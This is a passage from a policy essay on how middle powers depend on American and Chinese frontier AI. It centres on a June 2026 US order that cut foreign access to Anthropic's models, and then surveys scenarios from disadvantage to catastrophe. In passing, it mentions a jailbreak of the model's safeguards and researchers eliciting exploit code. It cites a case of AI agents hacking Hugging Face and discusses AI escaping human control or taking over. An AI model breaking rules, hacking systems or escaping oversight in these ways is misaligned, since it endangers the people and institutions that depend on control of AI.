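Canada, France and other rich middle powers are better placed than Kazakhstan. They already buy the best American models and belong to most of the forums that African states are missing from. But they object that another government can end this access to models whenever it chooses, as the US government did for eighteen days in June 2026. The episode is a good test of whether the power to cut off access does harm even before a government uses it.

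### Carney at Davos

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known statement of the complaint at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the official text on his website, he argued that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a country could not go on believing in mutual benefit "when integration becomes the source of your subordination". He borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's image of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in the shop window without believing it, to avoid trouble. Carney said that countries such as Canada had done much the same when they praised a rules-based order they knew to be partly false.

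Carney devoted only one sentence of the speech specifically to AI. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft. He mentioned American hegemony once, for the public goods it had provided, and China once, as a new strategic partner of Canada, but he did not describe an AI duopoly.

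Carney twice used the word "subordination", which describes a relation, and said that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon accepts what it is offered. Both remarks come close to the complaint of domination, but most of his argument is about prudence. He called diversification "classic risk management" and compared it to buying insurance. People insure against events that may happen, so by that comparison a country that fears losing access has no grievance against its supplier until the supplier cuts it off.

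Carney also asked middle powers to hold allies and rivals to the same standard. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, notes that his government has been relatively silent about American sanctions on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court. The criticism is fair, but the silence is also some evidence for Carney's diagnosis, because a government that depends on the United States has good reason to stay quiet.

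### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United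 States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Early press accounts pointed to a jailbreak that a well-known hacker had posted on X on 10 June. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

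The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department inform a company that specific exports need a licence. The second ground fits the order badly because, as the Harvard Law Review notes, the rule concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered almost everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident. According to the journal, Anthropic also had a plausible defence in an exception for widely disseminated software, but the company complied that evening.

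The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has mostly used them to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. By several accounts, it was also the first export control on specific AI models (Stanciuc (2026), *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)).

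Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

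### How the allies reacted

The order restricted access by nationality, with no exemption for allies. It applied even to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and to Canada, whose government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026).

G7 leaders met three days later at Evian, France, amid what Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, calls Europe's fear of an American "kill switch". French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He pleaded with the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if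 they turned access on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

French politicians on both the left and right shared this concern, as Christakis documents in *The Anthropic episode*. Bruno Retailleau, on the right, warned that others can cut off a dependent nation overnight. Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", using a word that the African Union's strategy avoids.

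The European Commission was milder. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the episode illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures must not discriminate against partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that he also called it a "shared challenge". The demand for equal treatment concerns Europe's standing with Washington. An order that barred only Russians and Chinese would have met that demand while leaving Washington with the same power over Europe.

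Carney's reaction was the most surprising. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In his view, it would be wrong to accept the situation and fail to diversify. He may have had diplomatic reasons for saying this, since Canada sends more than 70% of its exports to the United States and their trade agreement was up for renewal. But if taken at face value, the remark supports the prudent reading of the Davos speech. When Carney says that it is never a good idea to have only one option, he is treating concentration as a risk that a sensible buyer spreads.

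Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were all "quite annoyed and upset". That would include Britain and Japan, but this is a researcher's description, and their governments may have used gentler words. India, which attended the summit as a guest, also has a stake because Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries.

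G7 leaders at Evian discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A White House official said only that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies and remained committed to addressing its security concerns (The Jerusalem Post).

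Such a plan would satisfy much of what Macron asked for. He did not object to keeping frontier models from some countries, and said that democracies ultimately want to deny them to authoritarian regimes. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wanted the G7 to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Both men were arguing about which countries should have frontier AI, and wanted their own included. A list of trusted partners could give France secure access and leave Indonesia as exposed as before, or more exposed if belonging to the list became the normal way to get a frontier model.

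### 11 June, 13 June and 1 July

If a French ministry had started using Fable 5 as soon as it came out, its position on three dates would have been as follows.

| | 11 June | 13 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Available | Switched off | Available, with a stricter filter |
| Older American models | Available | Available | Available |
| Washington's power to end access | In place, never used on a model | In use | In place, used once |
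| What the ministry knows | A cut-off is possible in theory | A cut-off has happened | It could happen again within hours |

The ministry probably lost little between 11 and 13 June. It had used Fable 5 for three days at most and could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A security team searching hospital software for flaws had more to lose, because attackers would keep working while it waited.

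The ministry had Fable 5 on both 11 June and 1 July, and on both dates the US government could have taken it away under the same 2018 law. Few people in Paris would have accepted that this power harmed the ministry only while the government was using it, which would mean that the harm ended on 1 July and the ministry had no further reason to complain.

One explanation is that learning about the risk of a cut-off created new burdens for the ministry. It now has to pay for a fallback, test a second model and consider more carefully whether to build a tax system on the first. The supplier's power to cut off access can therefore do damage even when it is not used. But these burdens depend on the ministry knowing about the risk, and an official who had never considered it bore none of them on 11 June.

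The other explanation is that the ministry had been at Washington's mercy all along and only noticed in June. This is the claim of domination, and the events of June cannot prove it, because a government that wanted only to reduce its risk would have reacted in the same way. But they do rule out the view that the ministry had nothing to worry about on 11 June because Washington would never do such a thing to an ally. Even someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference must now accept that the probability was well above zero.

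The case is also good evidence that Washington can use this power almost at will. One department acted without an outside review and gave the company no detailed reasons. According to reports that Christakis cites, it set a ninety-minute ultimatum and did not consult allies. It is less clear whether the department acted with impunity. The order angered six allied governments, gave investors a reason to doubt American AI companies and ended after eighteen days. Those consequences were real, but no foreign government could impose a penalty or appeal the order.

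A supplier can also change what it supplies. To address the government's concern, Anthropic worked with it to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A French programmer who returned to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore found a slightly different model, changed after talks between Anthropic and officials in Washington. No one in France took part in that decision, though the change may have been an improvement.

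### What stayed changed

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* lists the order as revoked. Lutnick's final letter lifted the licence requirement but did not limit the department's power to impose another. Members of Congress had written to him on 18 June about what they saw as a "significant new application" of export controls to AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

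The larger change is in how the American government and American developers deal with each other. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American law requires such approval for AI models in general. Anthropic also made new commitments to give the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, computing power for testing, and advance access to its threat reports. It said it hoped this could become a template for global coordination, but the commitments are to Washington. A French ministry has no such arrangement, so although its access is back, it is further removed from decisions about these models than it was on 11 June.

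In Europe, the order added momentum to existing policies. The Commission had presented a technological sovereignty package earlier that month, and Macron's promise of funding continued an older ambition.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at*, argues that middle powers are worrying about the wrong thing, because private companies now hold much of the power that Carney attributes to states. Events in June 2026 count against this view, because Anthropic had to withdraw its best products within hours because of one letter, even though investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Newman is right, however, that the company also made choices. The letter mentioned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut down access worldwide. Anthropic also decides which governments to approach as partners for Mythos. A ministry that uses these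 models has to stay on good terms with both the company and the state.

### Does every import carry this risk?

Defenders of the United States can point out that any import can be cut off. In March 2021 Italy used European Union rules to block a shipment of about 250,000 doses of Covid vaccine to Australia. The Dutch government decides which countries may buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Australia was not subordinate to Italy, so relying on a foreign supplier is not enough to make a country subordinate.

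That is a good reply to loose claims of subjection, but AI services differ from most imports because a cut-off takes effect at once. A country can store gas for the winter, and an airliner can keep flying for some time after the manufacturer stops sending parts. Nobody can store the answers of a model that runs on someone else's computers, because the model produces them only when a user asks.

The other difference is that a rival American supplier is a much weaker alternative. A ministry could replace Anthropic's model with OpenAI's fairly quickly, but Lutnick could send OpenAI the same letter. Competition among five American suppliers would normally weaken a complaint about dependence. It protects a buyer well against one company's bankruptcy or price rises, but hardly at all against the US government.

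The harm from losing access depends on what a country uses AI for. Losing Fable 5 in June 2026 was a nuisance for most users, far less serious than losing gas in January. If tax offices, power grids and hospitals come to need frontier models every hour, it will be harder to defend comparing AI to ordinary imports.

### The security grounds

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble who criticised the order, also offers the best defence of the American motives. On his account, the nationality rule came from the statute, and nobody was aiming at Europe. According to press reports, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. When it wanted to compel the company, export control was the strongest tool immediately available. Export control law governs foreigners' access but offers no obvious basis for stopping Americans from using an American model at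 home. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare an emergency over a threat with a substantial foreign source, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not recalling products. The United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s while Americans remained free to use it.

This is a persuasive reading of the first two weeks. Christakis stresses that Americans lost the models too, which suggests the aim was not to favour them. But on 26 June, American organisations became the first to regain access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its international partners. Officials may have found domestic organisations easier to check, but for those few days some American organisations had access that allies did not.

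The security concern looks weaker now than it must have on 12 June. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it wanted to sell Fable 5, but according to Christakis, *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. But Anthropic had itself said that Mythos was too dangerous for wide release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. An official who learns of a flaw in such a product on a Friday afternoon has some excuse for acting before the tests are complete.

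Nationality was still a poor test of danger, since the order covered a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal. Christakis makes the same criticism and adds that European authorities would have come under pressure to act if they had received a similar warning.

Even if the grounds for cutting off access were excellent, part of the allies' complaint would still be valid. Somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, and waiting for thirty governments to consent might be worse for everyone, including France. But allies could have been shown the evidence within a few days and given some way to contest it. The statutory process Anthropic has demanded, which would be transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, would not give them either, because a fair American process can still be limited to Americans.

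### What China can withdraw

Fortune noted that the Evian agenda reflected worries about reliance on American AI and on Chinese supply chains. The reliance on China is different because China's strongest leverage over rich countries is in materials.

| What a country uses | Who can stop it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| An American model through an API | The company or the US government | It stops at once |
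| American AI chips | The US government | No new chips arrive, but installed ones keep running |
| A Chinese model through an API | The company or the Chinese government | It stops at once |
| A Chinese model already downloaded | Nobody abroad | It keeps running |
| Chinese rare earths | The Chinese government | Factories run down their stocks, then slow or stop |

China has used its power over materials in a trade dispute with the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By early June European makers of car parts had shut several production lines. Like the French users of Fable 5 a year later, these companies were not the main target.

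A mineral cut-off takes effect more slowly than an API cut-off, because buyers have stocks, and it does not stop a model that is already running. But the lost supply can be harder to replace, since a new mine and refinery may take ten years, while a user who loses Fable 5 can switch to a slightly weaker model the same afternoon. Carney said at Davos that Canada was forming buyers' clubs with the G7 to diversify the supply of critical minerals, so his concern about concentrated supply extends well beyond American technology companies.

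Chinese companies also sell AI through APIs and cloud services, which give Beijing the same kind of power that Washington used in June. A ministry that sends requests to Moonshot's servers in China could lose the service just as fast, and has to trust Moonshot and the Chinese state with its data. The same goes for surveillance or telecoms systems that a Chinese vendor still operates after the sale.

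### A model on the ministry's own machines

If Beijing had also ordered its developers to bar all foreigners on 12 June, customers of Moonshot's API would have lost access just as Anthropic's did. A ministry that had already downloaded one of Moonshot's open-weight models could have kept using it without interruption. The Chinese government can no longer interfere with that particular model, whatever its intentions, which gives the ministry more protection than an American promise of good behaviour would.

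A state that relies on Chinese releases still depends on Beijing and the companies for newer models. Beijing could forbid new releases, or the companies could keep their best models for paying customers. A ministry could go on using the copy it already has, but the model's information would become outdated and newer models would outperform it. AI improves so quickly that a model that is adequate today may be useless against next year's cyberattacks.

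Chips are a more immediate limit. Moonshot's K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry needs at least seven to load one copy, and many more to serve a large staff. It will probably buy them from Nvidia, with Washington's permission. If that permission ends, the ministry's existing chips will keep working but it cannot add more or replace them, so the effects would be slower than those of losing access to an API.

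Many governments will rent computers to avoid the expense of buying them. If they rent from Amazon or Microsoft, even a Chinese model will run under American jurisdiction, and an order to the cloud company could stop it. Unlike a customer of Fable 5, the government can move its copy of the model to another host, provided it has found one with enough chips. A European host would be safer from a sudden order, though it too would need American chips.

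Censorship built into a Chinese model remains when a user downloads it. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and models trained for that market may evade questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, or give slanted answers. This matters more to an education ministry than to an office that wants to sort invoices. A user who has the weights can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had altered to answer such questions. Retraining takes skill and money, and it works best on faults the user already knows to look for, so a subtle bias or a deliberately hidden flaw might survive it.

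But the Chinese developer can put such things into a downloaded model only once, before release. The ministry can then test the same unchanging copy for as long as it likes and share the results with other governments. The provider of a hosted model can change its behaviour for every user at any time, as Anthropic did at the end of June. An American model may well be more truthful about Taiwan, and for many uses that will determine the choice, but the ministry has to keep checking whether the model has changed since it was tested.

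## How grave a harm: disadvantage, subordination or catastrophe

Losing Fable 5 for eighteen days was an inconvenience for most of its foreign users. Some researchers expect far worse from the contest between the United States and China, including the end of self-government in every other country. Critics blame concentrated AI capability for harms of both sizes, which fall into three degrees:

- **Disadvantage:** a country's people are poorer or worse served than they need be, and better access would repair the harm.
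- **Subordination:** foreign governments or companies in effect set some of the country's policies, and escaping their influence would take many years.
- **Catastrophe:** the country permanently loses its self-government, or its people do not survive.

Subordination goes further than domination, which requires only the power to interfere. A country is subordinate once that power has changed its policies, as when a ministry weakens a law for fear of losing its supplier.

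Disadvantage can turn into subordination. Modern Diplomacy warns that middle-income countries could get stuck in lower-value roles such as hosting data centres. At first, such a country only earns less than it might have. It becomes subordinate if its government is later afraid to tax or regulate the data centres because too much of the economy depends on them.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models when an economic lead in AI becomes permanent. It tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI spreads faster through an economy, wide use helps developers improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. The follower benefits from imitation and from the time it takes the leader to build things. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. The follower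 caught up in some runs, but in others even a modest early lead grew until the follower could no longer contest it, which could happen without AI that improves itself.

In Sytsma's model, followers gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by waiting, so a country cannot assume that a disadvantage will stay reversible. But Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that it stays under control, and that the follower is a serious rival to the leader, which Kenya is not. A permanent economic gap also need not mean subordination, since New Zealand governs itself even though it will never catch up with the American economy.

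### What officials have said

Official statements about concentration mostly describe the first two degrees.

| Text or speech | Strongest wording about concentration | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| UN Advisory Body, 2024 | "Technological dependency" | Subordination, in passing |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Outside influence "may undermine national sovereignty" | Subordination |
| BRICS leaders in Rio, 2025 | New technological dependence, if a few actors control AGI | Subordination, conditionally |
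| Carney at Davos, 2026 | Integration as "the source of your subordination" | Subordination |
| Lula in New Delhi, 2026 | Control by a few is "domination" | Subordination |
| Modi in New Delhi, 2026 | AI must not be "a monopoly" | Disadvantage |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | "Structural barriers" to research infrastructure | Disadvantage |

None of the seven falls under catastrophe. Some placements are generous, since Carney was speaking about trade and finance as well as AI, and Lula's complaint was partly about the price of data. The Advisory Body warned that nobody understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully, but it treated this as separate from concentration.

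A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 went further. Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, considers superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in most or all fields. It lists risks including "global tyranny" by a single unconstrained actor, and human extinction or disempowerment by AI that nobody controls. The report gives Cass-Beggs and da Mota's opinions, not the Canadian government's, but Canadian officials had discussed catastrophe ten months before Carney spoke of subordination at Davos.

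### What experts feared in May 2024

The Advisory Body had better evidence of how serious experts thought these harms were. In May 2024, the office of the UN technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the Advisory Body. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse or more widespread in the next 18 months. Seventy-four percent were concerned or very concerned about inequalities arising from unequal control and ownership of AI. Only damage to the reliability of information (78%) and the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%) worried more of them. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous action, such as AI agents escaping human control.

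Annex E of the Advisory Body's report gives the average ratings by region of nationality.

| Region | Respondents | Unequal control | Unintended autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67 | 4.29 | 3.32 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Western Europe and others | 175 | 4.06 | 2.95 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 63 | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.85 | 2.85 |

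Among these experts, those from outside the Western group were only slightly more worried than Western experts about unequal control (4.14 against 4.06), but clearly more worried about autonomous action (3.28 against 2.95). This does not fit the view, sometimes held, that runaway AI is a Western worry and inequality a Southern one. On unequal control, the gap between women (4.28) and men (3.95) was about four times the gap between Western and other experts.

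The organisers invited people through their own networks and referrals rather than at random, and half of the respondents were Western nationals. Only thirteen were Eastern Europeans, too few to support conclusions about Eastern Europe. The question about control gave individuals, corporations and other institutions as examples of who might gain wealth and power, but did not mention states, so a high score does not show how respondents view an AI duopoly.

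The 18-month horizon matters even more, because an expert who thought superintelligence might end self-government in 2035 had no reason to give autonomous action a high score in 2024. The ratings also mix how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Opinion may also have changed since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a real case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

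### Four outcomes for two countries

It is not clear what winning the AI contest would mean, though Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, finds three competing ideas of victory among American and Chinese strategists. A military victory would come from building decisive weapons first, and the winner would guard its models closely. An economic victory would come from selling as much AI as possible, which Leicht thinks could spread AI fairly evenly and might be the most stable arrangement. The third idea falls between these two: a power could build a sphere of influence by trading access to its AI for loyalty.

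For outsiders, any kind of victory means one power has a lead the other can no longer contest. The alternatives are a lasting duopoly, in which neither gets that far ahead, and wide dispersal, in which many countries can build advanced AI. The table compares the likely results for South Korea, a US ally that makes much of the world's AI memory, and Indonesia, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement that joined BRICS in 2025. The entries are judgements and assume that people stay in control of the AI.

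| Outcome | South Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| US victory | Disadvantage while Washington shares its AI, subordination if it stops | Probably subordination, with no alliance to appeal to |
| Chinese victory | Subordination, next door to the winner and without a strong protector | Probably subordination, milder if China still releases open models |
| Lasting duopoly | Disadvantage, with pressure to cut ties with China | Disadvantage, with two suppliers to bargain with |
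| Wide dispersal | More independence, but possibly more dangerous neighbours | More suppliers, if any of them will sell to it |

A US victory could hurt both South Korea and Indonesia because it would end the rivalry that gives them leverage. Today Washington needs South Korean memory chips and would like to keep Indonesia out of China's camp. After a decisive victory, it would need the chips less and would have no serious rival camp to worry about. A Chinese victory could hurt both countries for the same reason, so Indonesia might well prefer that neither side ever wins.

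Many people in Seoul would disagree, with good reason. They would compare an American victory with a Chinese one, not with an endless contest, which they cannot count on. The United States has also been far ahead before. From 1945 to 1949 only it had nuclear weapons, and Western Europe recovered with its protection and money. But the United States wanted strong allies then because it faced the Soviet Union, and victory over China would remove the equivalent reason to want them.

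Chatham House describes siding fully with one superpower as a strategy in which a state gives up other partnerships in return for guaranteed access, better treatment, security and lower costs. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. A country that does this well could be richer under an American lead than it is now. It would still have less bargaining power, and whether that counts as a harm depends on how much it expects to need that power.

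The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the dilemma other states face if the duopoly lasts. Those that adopt American or Chinese AI become dependent on it, and those that hold off to avoid dependence fall behind economically, scientifically and militarily. Holding off also does not protect them from AI's harms. An essay by Winter-Levy and Leicht, summarised in UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, argues that lost jobs and AI-assisted crime will reach even countries that get none of the gains.

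Some states can use the rivalry to protect themselves. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India and finds that such countries delay and hedge, align with a power only on selected issues, or broker agreement between rival sets of rules. These tactics work while the two powers compete peacefully. If each had a superintelligence it could control, Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a risk of "hyperwar", and hedging would be dangerous for South Korea.

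Dispersing power widely would give outsiders the most independence, but could lead to violence. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives arguments for and against it. With several strong powers, the failure of one political system would not be a failure for the whole world, and countries could try different ways of governing a society with advanced AI. But war might be more likely, competition could push countries into reckless development, and biological weapons would be harder to contain.

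### The argument for catastrophe

The most developed case that other countries face catastrophe comes from researchers at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assume that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, and concentrate on the case in which progress is fast. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

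1. AI takes over the main work of AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing.
2. A large enough lead brings a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning military power that no other country can resist.
3. The American and Chinese governments both see this and race to superintelligence.
4. The race ends in one of three ways. One power gains permanent dominance, the power that is losing attacks while it still can, or the AI escapes human control.
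5. Middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it.
6. Their security therefore depends entirely on events outside their control.

Step 5 needs some defence, since the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply things that AI developers cannot do without. Amadori and colleagues accept that these countries could delay the race by withholding supplies, but expect the superpowers to build replacement supply chains within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers such as France could threaten to use their weapons, but a nuclear threat works best against a clear act like an invasion, and AI research does not become intolerable at any obvious point. A nuclear power also cannot start with a small penalty and raise it, so its threat would be hard to believe.

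A middle power could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24%. A non-aligned country does not need a particular side to win, but it has less reason than an ally does to expect mercy from the winner.

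Middle powers lose in every outcome in the sense that, even in the best case, an ally would have no recourse against anything the winner did. South Korea might keep its parliament, courts and prosperity for a century under a benevolent American superintelligence. By Pettit's definition it would still be permanently dominated, but many South Koreans would not call that a catastrophe, whereas war and loss of control are catastrophes by any definition.

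Other work reaches similar conclusions by looking at the leading states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that make the race attractive to the United States also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state overwhelming power, its rivals have reason to attack before that state builds it, unless they fail to see the danger, cannot detect the project or think they can still win the race. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the governments of India, France and Brazil lose control of their countries too.

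In the newest of these papers, Rendall and colleagues describe the present world as anarchy in the technical sense, since no authority stands above states. A state with superintelligence could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. If the state lost control of the AI, the AI might take that place instead.

### What the race is worth to a country that cannot win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the leaders' choice as a game in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. If the AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Both sides lose C in a catastrophe, and racing carries a 15% risk of one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. As C rises, pausing can become the self-interested choice for both states.

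The model leaves out all other states because so few have the computing power and talent for superintelligence. But it is easy to add one. A state that cannot win can do no better than a safe loss. Suppose that two evenly matched leaders race, that the overall risk of catastrophe is 15%, and that W is 0.7, one of the values Roussel and colleagues use. The average results are:

Each leader: 0.85 × (1 + 0.3)/2 − 0.15C = 0.5525 − 0.15C

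The outsider: 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15C = 0.255 − 0.15C

If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), each leader's expected payoff is about 0.25 and the outsider's is about −0.05. The race is still worth running for each leader, but for the outsider it is slightly worse on average than certain defeat by a winner who takes everything.

The figures are illustrative, but the difference does not depend on them. If all three states value a world without the race equally, the outsider will want to stop the race at a lower estimate of the danger than the leaders will, because it bears the same risk but has no chance of winning.

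### Slow progress, copying and allies

However, AI may not improve that fast. Segal writes that its effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, and that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if today's methods keep working as many in the leading laboratories expect. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions must be manufactured and procured before they change the balance of power.

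Slower progress would undermine steps 1 and 2, but middle powers would still be in danger, mainly of subordination instead of catastrophe. Amadori and colleagues expect that if American and Chinese companies automated large parts of other countries' economies, those countries would lose much of their diplomatic leverage. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes how this could happen. If AI replaces American workers, the US government can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lost their jobs, but if it replaces Portuguese workers, the profits are in California, where Portugal cannot easily tax them.

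Another objection is that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether imitation will stay easy or become slower and more expensive. Some researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any lead short-lived. That would protect China and the United States well against a victory by the other. It would help Indonesia much less, because a stolen or downloaded model needs a great many chips to run. Even a lead of a few months could be enough for victory if AI research had become very fast by then.

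The political scientist James Fearon doubts step 2. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence trying to find and destroy them. If so, a country with a secure nuclear force could not be conquered, however far behind it was in AI. This is reassuring for France, but most countries worried about concentration have no nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that the losing side would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. This objection is less comforting than it sounds, because if fewer races end in war, more will end in dominance by one power or in loss of control.

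The best objection is that the leaders need allies. Forethought accepts that superintelligence is coming, probably from American companies, and that by default the United States could produce, say, 99% of the world's output. But nobody knows whether the United States would beat China, and it needs other countries' chips, factories and diplomatic support to do so. AI also creates value only when combined with things like factories, trained people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those things. Access to frontier AI might then be enough to keep middle powers economically important.

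This is a real weakness in step 5, because countries with that kind of leverage can do more than pick a patron and hope. But the leverage mostly belongs to rich countries with a place in the chip industry, and it would shrink as the superpowers built their own supplies. Forethought itself thinks the allies would need a credible threat to side with China, which is hard to imagine from Japan. For Indonesia or Kenya, Amadori and colleagues' conclusion still holds almost unchanged.

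It is very uncertain whether the race will end in catastrophe, but the risk makes the complaint about exclusion much more serious, because two governments are taking that risk for 191 others. A voter in Jakarta faces the same danger as a voter in Ohio but cannot vote for a US president who promises to slow the race.

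## What the proposed remedies would and would not repair

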